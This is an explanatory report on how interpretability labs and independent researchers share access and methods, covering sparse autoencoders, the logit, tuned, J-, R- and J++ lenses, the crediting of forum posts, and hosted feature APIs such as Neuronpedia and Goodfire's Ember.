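# How interpretability labs and independent researchers work together

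## What interpretability research needs access to, and who controls it

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals as well as its answers. A handful of companies train the most capable models and keep those internals private. Many of the people who develop interpretability methods work elsewhere, at universities, nonprofits and other companies, or on their own. Outsiders can freely study models whose weights anyone may download, but to study a private model they need an arrangement with the company that owns it. Such arrangements now include hosted tools, prizes, fellowships, joint papers and, since November 2026, supervised work inside a lab. Their value to a researcher depends largely on which parts of the model the researcher can access.

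### Activations, features and the tools for reading them

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input, and these stay the same from one prompt to the next. As the model processes a text, the layers produce another set of numbers, called activations, which change with every token.

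Researchers often can't make sense of activations by taking one neuron at a time and looking for the inputs that make its value large. In a small model examined in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Researchers call such a combination a feature, which is a direction in the space of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) sets a demanding test for the term. A feature's activity must predict that the concept is present, and changing it must change what the model does. The same work adds that a direction found for a concept such as refusal may be only one of several ways the model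 represents it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for features without anyone naming them in advance. It is a small second network that researchers train on activations collected from the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this input (never below zero), and b is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes the SAE to use few features for each token. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

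In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest had about 34 million features, and in all three, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The SAEs were far from complete. Each explained only part of the variance in the activations (at least 65%), and roughly 65% of the largest one's features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

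One of the 34 million features tracks the Golden Gate Bridge. A traveller's remark about having to hit the road to see the bridge before sunset is among the texts that activate it most. As the model reads a sentence like that, the feature's strength is low or zero on most words and jumps at the name of the bridge, where researchers say the feature "fires". It fires more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

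Researchers commonly label a feature by collecting examples that activate it and asking a language model what the examples have in common. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) walk through this procedure in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*. The strongest examples can mislead, so it helps to test the feature on new text. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, which introduces a public website for browsing features, describes a feature that seemed to be about Star Wars. When given a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, the feature fired on those names.

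Steering changes a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a direction in its activations while it runs. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when Anthropic tried this with the bridge feature, the model's responses began to focus on the bridge. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a chosen property, such as deception, without changing the model. Unlike an SAE, it usually needs labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but researchers need an intervention to establish whether the model uses it.

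### Kinds and levels of access

Researchers can't do any of this work through a chat window. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from eight billion data points, and steering requires changing activations as well as reading them. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts what researchers might need into five categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and a "meta" category for training data, earlier versions and background information.

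Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) later grouped similar items into three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. AL1 is black-box access, where outsiders can query the model and read its outputs but get minimal information about how the company built it. AL2 adds grey-box controls and more information. AL3 is white-box access to the internals, with comprehensive information. The paper is for evaluators who test, for example, whether a model can assist a cyberattack, so the levels fit interpretability work imperfectly, as the table shows.

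| What the researcher gets | What it is good for in interpretability | Category in Bucknall and Trager | Lowest level in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sampling | Finding behaviour worth explaining | Sampling | AL1 |
| Token probabilities | Measuring how an intervention shifts the next word | Sampling | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning on custom data | Building variants with a known trait and comparing their internals | Fine-tuning | AL2 |
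| Reading activations | Training SAEs and probes | Inspecting | AL3 |
| Reading gradients | Tracing which internals influence an output | Inspecting | AL3 |
| Changing activations | Steering, or switching off a component to see what breaks | Modifying | AL3 |
| Weights | Studying the fixed computation itself | Inspecting and modifying | No separate entry |
| Training checkpoints | Finding when a feature or ability appears | Meta | AL1, for sampling only |
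| Training data | Linking behaviour to what the model learned from | Meta | Broad topics at AL1, detailed contents at AL3 |
| Dictionaries the lab has already trained | Studying features without training an SAE | No entry | No entry |

Charnock and colleagues include some view of activations in their general description of grey-box access, but their itemised list for AL2 leaves activations out, so interpretability researchers should assume they will need AL3. Neither scheme covers ready-made dictionaries, which matter a good deal in practice because an outsider cannot train an SAE on a private model without a supply of its activations. Labelling the features also costs money. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that released an open tool for the job, put the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000.

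One researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed said that interpretability research needs access to "everything". Their count of published work is consistent with that answer. Of 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models that the researchers' own organisation had built, nine used open models, two used a mixture, and none worked through a company's programming interface (API) alone. The sample started from the publications of five AI organisations and then added papers citing them, so it probably overstates the share of in-house work. This bias is less likely to explain why no paper relied on an API alone.

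In early 2023, when Bucknall and Trager gathered those papers, the restriction did limited harm. Most interpretability researchers were working on toy models, and interviewees thought the methods were too immature and too costly to use on the largest models. The restriction mattered more a year later, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* showed that SAEs worked on a production model. The company that owned the model could now run experiments that nobody outside could repeat. Templeton and colleagues left out the model's size and the units on some plots, and gave both safety and competition as reasons for keeping the model proprietary.

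A company could let researchers work with a model's internals without showing them the underlying values. A researcher could train a probe on the company's server without seeing the activations it learns from, or switch off a component without knowing its original values. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how far this could go. One thought that outsiders could map where a computation happens without learning the exact values. Another objected that any such service would reveal the number and sizes of the model's components. This worry has some basis. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities alone can let an outsider work out details of a model's architecture.

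Time is another limit. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2 and more for AL3, while outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues also found in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. That may soon change. Under agreements OpenAI signed in November, Goodfire, an interpretability company, is to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI still sets the terms, which NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

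### The organisations and people involved

Whoever controls a model's weights decides what anyone else can see of it. The frontier labs, mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, do their own interpretability research, and their staff can work on unreleased models. Labs can also share access with outsiders. For example, Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models along with Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs trained on them. Hussein and colleagues map 16,384 of Gemma Scope's features.

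Interpretability companies sell or apply methods for interpreting other organisations' models. The best known is Goodfire, which says its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Goodfire is only partly independent of the major AI labs. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Anthropic is among its backers, and OpenAI considered buying it before hiring it as an assessor. The other three assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which specialise in testing and monitoring AI systems.

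Other groups build and host shared tools. Neuronpedia lets users search some 50 million features and related vectors and steer models, and it has run an interpretability API since March 2024. It can host only what model owners and researchers release. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) let users put the activations of the open-weight models Llama and Gemma into words, using a method introduced that year.

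Mentoring programmes bring newcomers into the field and pair them with experienced researchers. The largest is MATS, the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program. It facilitated the work behind *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a paper on a variant of the SAE, and another organisation, AI Safety Support, funded two of its authors. Academics also contribute, often jointly with people outside universities. For example, the survey by Barez and colleagues has authors from Oxford, Tel Aviv and Edinburgh alongside people at EleutherAI, the company Martian and Anthropic. People with no institution are rarer in the formal literature. Bucknall and Trager found one paper by independent researchers among the 66 safety papers they analysed, but their count began with lab publications, so it will miss much of what independent researchers post on forums.

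People also move between labs and independent work. Callum McDougall reproduced Anthropic's feature dashboards in a tool that Neuronpedia adopted, and by May 2024 he was a co-author of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Nick Cammarata moved in the other direction, from OpenAI to Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. "Independent" therefore describes where someone worked when they did a particular piece of research.

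### Four degrees of adoption

Outsiders often hope that a lab will take up their results. It can do so to four different degrees:

1. The lab cites the result in a paper or post.
2. The lab reimplements it, writing its own version to check the finding or compare methods.
3. The lab builds on it, so that a piece of its published research depends on the outside result.
4. The lab uses it on its own models, to audit, monitor or train them.

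These degrees call for different evidence. A reference list is enough to establish a citation, while reimplementation needs code or reported experiments. To show that a lab built on something, its paper has to make clear what it took and where it used it. Outsiders can usually tell that a lab used a method on its own models only if the lab discloses it, for example in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Counting a citation as use would credit an outside method with protecting models on which it may never have been run. A lab can also use a method internally and publish nothing, so the public record shows only the minimum extent of use.

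When a lab publishes work that resembles earlier outside research, the resemblance is weaker evidence of borrowing than it looks. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) reported that sparse autoencoders trained on a language model's activations yield features that are easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used the same basic technique, on 4 October. The order of the dates makes it look as if Anthropic borrowed the idea.

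Bricken and colleagues give a different history. They cite the outside paper as the culmination of work that "independently investigated" SAEs in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, an earlier Anthropic paper that had listed dictionary learning among the ways to find hidden features. Anthropic had meanwhile tried several of those methods, including training models without superposition, before settling on SAEs. Both groups could also draw on decades of research into sparse coding. This is the lab's own account, and it leaves some room for influence, because Bricken and colleagues call their SAE "similar to" one in an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and others, and Sharkey also co-wrote the outside paper. That wording fits borrowing and coincidence equally well, so it is evidence only of a citation, the first degree.

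By May 2024, Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the outside paper, was at Anthropic and an author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Hiring a researcher brings in skill and judgement, but it does not show which earlier results the lab later used. Showing that the lab used a particular result requires more specific evidence, such as shared code or a statement by the lab that it took the method from outside.

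## How methods posted on forums reach the labs

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens, a new tool for reading activations, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* and wrote that it incorporates an improvement from the R-lens. Researchers outside the company had posted the R-lens on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research that shares its posts with the larger forum LessWrong. The R-lens was a modification of an Anthropic method that goes back to a LessWrong post from 2020. SAEs also developed through a mixture of forum posts and lab papers, but it is much harder to tell who took what from whom.

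### The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens

A language model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

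In August 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, suggested on LessWrong that researchers could take this last step early. The logit lens treats the vector h at an intermediate layer as if it had already reached the end of the model:

logit lens: softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The logit lens shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. The lens needs no training, and nostalgebraist could try it on GPT-2 because OpenAI had released the weights.

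The logit lens works only where an intermediate layer represents concepts in roughly the same directions as the last layer does. Nora Belrose and colleagues tackled this problem in March 2023 with the tuned lens. It adds a correction for each layer, a matrix A and an offset b, and trains both to make the early reading match the model's final output:

tuned lens: softmax(W_U · norm(A·h + b))

Anthropic's version appeared on 6 July 2026, when Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. This also multiplies h by a matrix, but researchers calculate the matrix from the model's own gradients instead of training it to predict the output. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in h changes. The J-lens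 uses an average of many Jacobians:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

J-lens: softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

The lens averages the Jacobian over token positions t, over each position t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging isolates the general tendency. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words the model might eventually say as well as its next word.

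In one prompt, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The model has to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". Both lenses showed "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers. In earlier layers, the J-lens showed "color" where the logit lens showed meaningless fragments such as "vah". A toy model with a two-number residual stream and a vocabulary of just "vah" and "color" shows how this can happen. Let the row of W_U for "vah" be (1, 0) and the row for "color" be (0, 1), and let h be (2, 1).

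- The logit lens scores "vah" at 2 and "color" at 1, so it reads "vah".
- Suppose that the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers. J then has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and J·h is (1, 2). The J-lens scores "vah" at 1 and "color" at 2, so it reads "color".

Normalisation divides both numbers by the same amount and doesn't change the order. With the usual root-mean-square version, the winning token gets about 65% of the probability in each case.

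To compare the lenses systematically, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered these concepts better than the other two lenses on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and word associations. On the two-step questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the direction from either of the other lenses. The tuned lens came last because it had learned to predict the output so well. On the planet prompt, it ranked "red" first from about 38% of the way through the model and never ranked "Mars" first.

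Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic credit the premise of their method to the logit lens, which was introduced in a 2020 forum post, and the idea of a corrective map for each layer to the tuned lens. They relate their averaged Jacobian to academic work by Hernandez and colleagues on how models recall facts. They also ran both older lenses on Claude and still call the logit lens very useful in practice. Their work came almost six years after the post, by which time the logit lens had become a standard tool in interpretability research.

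### How outsiders tested the J-lens

Anthropic released its code with the paper and worked with Neuronpedia on a demonstration that runs on open-weight models. Before publication, it sent a draft to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, and asked him to review it publicly. For *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), Nanda and two scholars from the MATS mentoring programme, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four tokens of each, which had unusually large activations.

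Nanda concludes that they replicated the core claims, but the results varied a good deal between experiments.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Finding and swapping English concepts behind non-English prompts | Replicated |
| Recovering the correct spelling of a mistyped word | Replicated |
| Making a concept appear by telling the model to think about it | Moderate success |
| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak but positive effect |
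| Naming a concept that a passage evokes | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success because the test accepted only one answer |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The last three rows matter most for the claim that the J-lens reveals intermediate steps of reasoning. Nanda had called the same kinds of experiment some of the most convincing in Anthropic's paper. He thinks the two failures could be due to experimenter error or Qwen being a weaker model, and that the factual questions were too easy. If a model represents France and Paris in similar directions, swapping "France" for another country may amount to swapping the capital directly. These explanations are reasonable, but the step-by-step results still have less outside support than the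 word "replicated" suggests.

The method took little work to test. Nanda reports that a coding agent given the paper reproduced it fairly well, and that fitting a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight high-end chips, using only four prompts. In a new result, his team found that Qwen's J-lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. When they steered the model away from those tokens, it tended to miss the ambiguity. For example, when told that a boiled egg is hard to beat, the unsteered model recognised a pun, while the steered one praised eggs as a breakfast. Nanda calls this result preliminary because steering can also break a model in ways that look meaningful.

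A self-described beginner with an Intel Mac got less favourable results when comparing the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (124 million and 355 million parameters). The tester wrote a new implementation and confirmed that it matched the logit lens exactly when J was the identity matrix, as the formula requires. The tester then measured how highly each lens ranked the next token GPT-2 predicted, over 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, where the exception was a near tie. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens kept it in the top 43.

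The tester fitted the lens on 30 sequences, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Refitting on 150 sequences changed almost nothing, and Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to outperform rival methods on Sonnet 4.5. The choice of measure is a bigger problem. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, so the main GPT-2 result agrees with their paper. They consider this an advantage, because a lens that anticipates the output tends to hide the steps that lead to it.

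In the GPT-2 test, the J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting each of the next five tokens. This is harder to explain away, since one might expect a lens built around future words to do well there. But the test didn't look for unspoken intermediate concepts, and the logit lens is hard to beat on GPT-2, where Belrose and colleagues had found it works reasonably well. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter, did look for intermediate concepts in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and the J-lens did better. On the hardest tasks, though, both lenses scored close to zero (0.039 against 0.031 for poetry, and 0.053 against 0.003 for association), so very small models may have little for either lens to find.

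Other outsiders applied the method to questions the paper had left open. Gurnee and colleagues did not know when during training a model develops the representations the J-lens picks up. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides lenses for 24 checkpoints of an open model, the kind of material needed to find out. An outsider could not have made these for Claude. In *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer found that monitoring a small set of words with the lens adds almost no computation to generating text.

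Viswanath examined what the J-lens leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues had split a concept's vector into a J-space component, which a few J-lens directions can rebuild, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Viswanath injected the two parts separately into Llama 70B and found a similar divide. The model named concepts injected through the J-space part but denied noticing those injected through the remainder. But a natural language autoencoder, the tool Neuronpedia hosts for putting activations into words, identified the denied concepts almost every time. The J-lens can therefore miss information in the activations that affects the output, at least when a researcher has put it there.

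### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Gurnee and colleagues also reported that J-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. They could not tell whether those layers contain nothing readable or the lens fails there. The R-lens post argued that the lens fails. Software calculates a Jacobian with a backward pass, which starts at the last layer and works back one layer at a time. Errors can build up in the process, so the earliest layers would have the largest errors.

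The R-lens alters three steps of the model's backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that academics introduced in 2015 to explain image classifiers.

- **Normalisation.** This step divides a vector by its size. An ordinary gradient allows for the fact that changing the vector also changes its size, whereas the R-lens treats the size as fixed.
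- **The activation function.** Many models multiply a number z by a factor σ(z) between 0 and 1. The R-lens treats this factor as fixed too, so the sensitivity is simply σ(z).
- **Products.** Some layers multiply two branches, a and b. If both equal 3, the product is 9, but multiplying each branch by its ordinary gradient gives 9 for a and another 9 for b, which counts the product twice. The R-lens halves both gradients.

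On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. This example proves little by itself, because the model might just associate "Japan" with "sushi". A test on 30 two-step questions provides better evidence. The researchers deleted each lens's direction for the intermediate concept, and deleting the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more on nearly all the models. The R-lens had no advantage in reading the smallest models, and its advantage was greatest on the largest model tested, which has 284 billion parameters.

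Blank, who had worked on Nanda's replication, published matched J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models as *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. Both lenses in a pair use the same 25 prompts and the same settings, so any difference between them comes from the backward pass. The release also includes a version of the template lens that covers more than 13,000 words and phrases. Gurnee and colleagues had outlined the template lens in an appendix as a way to read concepts longer than one token.

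The J++ lens deals with a different source of noise. As Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain, the J-lens gives every token position equal weight, although some positions produce very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and adds them up with learned weights:

J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In the toy model, suppose that half the positions give the swap matrix from before and the other half give a noisy matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0). Their plain average has rows (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). It turns h = (2, 1) into (4.5, 1), so the lens gives "vah" again. If clustering separates the two groups, giving the noisy one a weight of zero restores the reading "color".

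Ayonrinde and Lindsey then add the R-lens's backward pass and a filter for spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens.

| Lens | First published | What it does to h before unembedding | Where the correction comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | August 2020 | Nothing beyond normalisation | No correction |
| Tuned lens | March 2023 | Multiplies by A and adds b | Training to match the final output |
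| J-lens | July 2026 | Multiplies by J | Average of ordinary gradients |
| R-lens | Between July and October 2026 | Multiplies by a modified J | Average of gradients with three altered steps |
| J++ lens | October 2026 | Multiplies by a weighted sum of Jacobians | R-lens gradients, with noisy clusters discarded |

A new Anthropic lens that contained an outside improvement appeared less than four months after the J-lens paper. Ayonrinde and Lindsey explicitly credit the outside work, so this is a clear case of a lab building on it. But it is not evidence that Anthropic uses the R-lens on Claude. Ayonrinde led the project through the company's fellowship programme, the public demonstration runs on Qwen 3.6 27B, and he and Lindsey ask readers to treat the note's contents like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

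Without that explicit credit, readers could easily make the mistake of assuming that the J++ lens came from the GPT-2 post. The GPT-2 tester had noticed that leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. That looks like the weakness the J++ lens was designed to fix. Anthropic didn't need the post to suspect a problem, because Gurnee and colleagues had already tried excluding early positions and positions with unusually large activations.

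### Sparse autoencoders and the problem of credit

The first step towards sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models also came from Anthropic, which published *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022. Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum. They cited Anthropic's work as their motivation and tested a simple remedy for superposition. They built artificial activations from features they had chosen, then trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer and a penalty on active features. The autoencoder recovered the original features. Their results on a small language model were incomplete, but they published early so that others could start using the method.

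In June and July 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs reported on LessWrong that they had replicated the toy-model result and moved on to small language models. Their September paper with Aidan Ewart, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey used EleutherAI's open-weight Pythia models. In October, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a much more detailed study of a one-layer model it had trained itself.

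Anthropic says the two groups worked independently, both starting from its 2022 paper. The public record partly supports this, since Anthropic had posed the problem before Conjecture worked on it. Conjecture was the first to publish this solution, but Zeyu Yun and colleagues had tried the general approach in 2021, when they applied dictionary learning to a transformer's activations. The record doesn't show whether the interim report changed what Anthropic did in the ten months before its own paper.

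Parallel discovery makes credit harder to assign, but it gives stronger evidence than one team following another's method would. Cunningham and colleagues studied the residual streams of existing models with several layers, while Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied the neurons of a single-layer model. Both found features easier to interpret than individual neurons.

It also happens between outsiders. In December 2024, Noa Nabeshima and a group led by Bart Bussmann posted the same improvement to SAEs on LessWrong within about a week of each other. They even chose the same name, Matryoshka SAEs, after an earlier machine-learning method that nests small representations inside larger ones. The improvement addresses a flaw in large dictionaries. A feature for words that begin with S might stop firing on "snake" once the SAE has a separate feature for snakes. A Matryoshka SAE makes the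 first few features rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Its training adds up the errors for each group size m:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − (b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)‖² + a penalty on active features

The early features have to stay general because they must do a reasonable job without the specialised ones. Nabeshima and Bussmann ended up writing the paper together, with Nanda as a co-author. Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, which it released in December 2025 as a collection of tools for its open Gemma 3 models.

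Transcoders also appeared on a forum before a lab used them. An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so the transcoder's features describe what the layer does. In a forum post in April 2024 and a paper that June, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda presented transcoders as a tool for studying how features interact. Anthropic used a variant that spans several layers in its 2025 work on circuit tracing. Its researchers also found that a transcoder trained to imitate a simple function on data with one repeated example may memorise that example, adding a feature that the original function doesn't have.

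By then the labs had begun to doubt sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the underlying method. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted negative results on the Alignment Forum. To test whether SAE features help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, the team compared probes built on a few SAE features with ordinary probes trained directly on activations. The SAE probes fit the training data but did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, while the ordinary probes remained close to perfect. The team made SAE research a lower priority. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) described a broader move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards methods that solve specific safety problems.

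Anthropic has since made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team historically concentrated on decomposing models into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Neither lab has dropped SAEs entirely. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after its negative results, and Gurnee and colleagues used SAEs and transcoders in several of their J-lens experiments. But a list of methods that labs once adopted would barely show how much their enthusiasm has cooled.

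### What helped these methods spread, and what the cases leave out

Nearly all of these methods came with downloadable code or trained lenses, and trying them on open-weight models took few resources. Cunningham and colleagues started with a model of 70 million parameters, and Nanda's team needed only 25 prompts. A lab researcher could therefore test one of these methods without negotiating access.

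Many of these methods also had a reader inside a lab, often before they were posted. Lindsey helped to conceive the J-lens and later co-wrote the note on J++. While at Google DeepMind, Nanda co-authored the work on transcoders and Matryoshka SAEs, supervised the J-lens replication, and judged the J-lens worth replicating on Google's Gemini. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* reports an experiment on J-lens directions in Qwen that Nanda suggested. The logit lens is the best example here of a method that spread without a supporter inside a lab, and it spread slowly.

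The cases in this section are ones that labs later credited or used, so they cannot show how often a good post fails. Open code and tests that need little computing power may be just as common among posts that failed. The GPT-2 test had public code and ran on an ordinary computer, but *Circuits Updates* does not mention it. The cases also cannot show whether having a reader inside a lab helps good ideas succeed or mainly determines which ones get noticed.

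Public comparisons could make personal contacts matter less. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) arranges many lens variants in a family tree and points readers to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing them, and to a MATS table for choosing between them. A lab could use such comparisons to find a promising lens by someone it has never heard of. The catalogue also gives a rough idea of how many variants exist, although it leaves out any its author never came across. A better estimate of the success rate would take every interpretability post from one month and check a few years later which ones labs had built on. It would still miss ideas that labs used without saying so.

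## Feature APIs and hosted model internals

Anyone with a decent graphics card can test a new lens on a small open model. Large open models are harder to work with because they need far more memory. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and storing activations takes more. Several services therefore run open-weight models on their own hardware and let researchers read or change the internals over the internet. A lab could in principle do the same with a private model, and Anthropic briefly tried it in 2024.

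### What happens in a feature API call

The simplest kind of service is a feature API, which sends SAE features to the user and keeps the activations on the host's servers. A typical session has five steps:

1. The user sends a prompt.
2. The host runs the model on it and copies the activations at one layer.
3. An SAE turns each activation vector into a list of feature strengths.
4. The host returns the strongest features, each with its number, its strength and a short label.
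5. The user picks a feature and a new strength, and the host generates text again with the changed activations.

The change in the last step usually comes down to one addition per token:

new activation = old activation + strength × feature direction

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, the old activation was (1, 2, −0.5), and the feature's direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8). At strength 5, the new activation is (4, 2, 3.5). The remaining layers then run as usual on the new vector. In a real example from Neuronpedia's documentation, a user asks Gemma 2 2B to continue "The most iconic structure on Earth is" with feature 3124 at layer 20 turned up. The service returns both the ordinary and steered continuations.

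Some hosts let users set a feature to a chosen value instead of adding to it. This needs some care, because an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, and putting its version into the model would do damage even if the user had changed nothing. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the solution. The host works out what the SAE missed and adds it back after the change:

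new activation = decode(changed features) + [old activation − decode(original features)]

Everything cancels except the feature the user changed, which leaves the steering formula again. If the feature in the toy example had an SAE activation of 2 and the user set it to 5, the host would add 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) and get (2.8, 2, 1.9).

Choosing how far to turn up a feature takes trial and error. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. Hints of pirate speech first appeared at strength 0.4, and the style changed completely at around 0.5. At 0.6 the model still had most of its facts right, but by 1.4 every factual claim was wrong. Claude, which graded the answers for coherence and pirate style, still gave the answer at 1.4 a high score.

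Finding the right feature can be just as hard. Goodfire had Claude label its features, but the labels were poor for many of the most influential ones. These fire on punctuation or formatting tokens, and Claude described the token but missed the information the model was storing there. Goodfire therefore also used gradients to rank features by their effect on the next word. Even so, some features had little or no effect when users changed them, while very similar-looking ones worked reliably.

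### Ember, Neuronpedia and NDIF

Goodfire launched its feature API, Ember, in December 2024 with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, although Neuronpedia had started one nine months earlier. Ember automated more of the process than Neuronpedia's API did. Given a short description of a behaviour, its Auto Steer mode chose which features to adjust and by how much. Users could also make steering conditional, for example by turning up a refusal feature whenever the model's features matched the pattern of a jailbreak. Early partners included Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which tests AI systems for weaknesses.

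Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous or explicit content and malicious behaviour from the set its users could see, as McGrath explains in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*. Safety researchers could apply for access to them by email. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% of those for the 70B model, but these figures include dead features, which never fire, so they overstate how much harmful material it took out. Still, anyone studying how a model handles violent requests would have wanted the features that were removed.

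By April 2025, Goodfire was using the name Ember for a more general interpretability platform, and in February 2026 it added a notice to its research posts saying that the SAE demo and API "have been deprecated". Its current product is Silico, launched in April 2026. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, Silico is available on request to companies that train or fine-tune models, and includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Verdantix, a research firm, also lists a macOS version for individual researchers. Silico is mainly useful to people who already have a model's weights, so it does little to give researchers access to the internals of other models.

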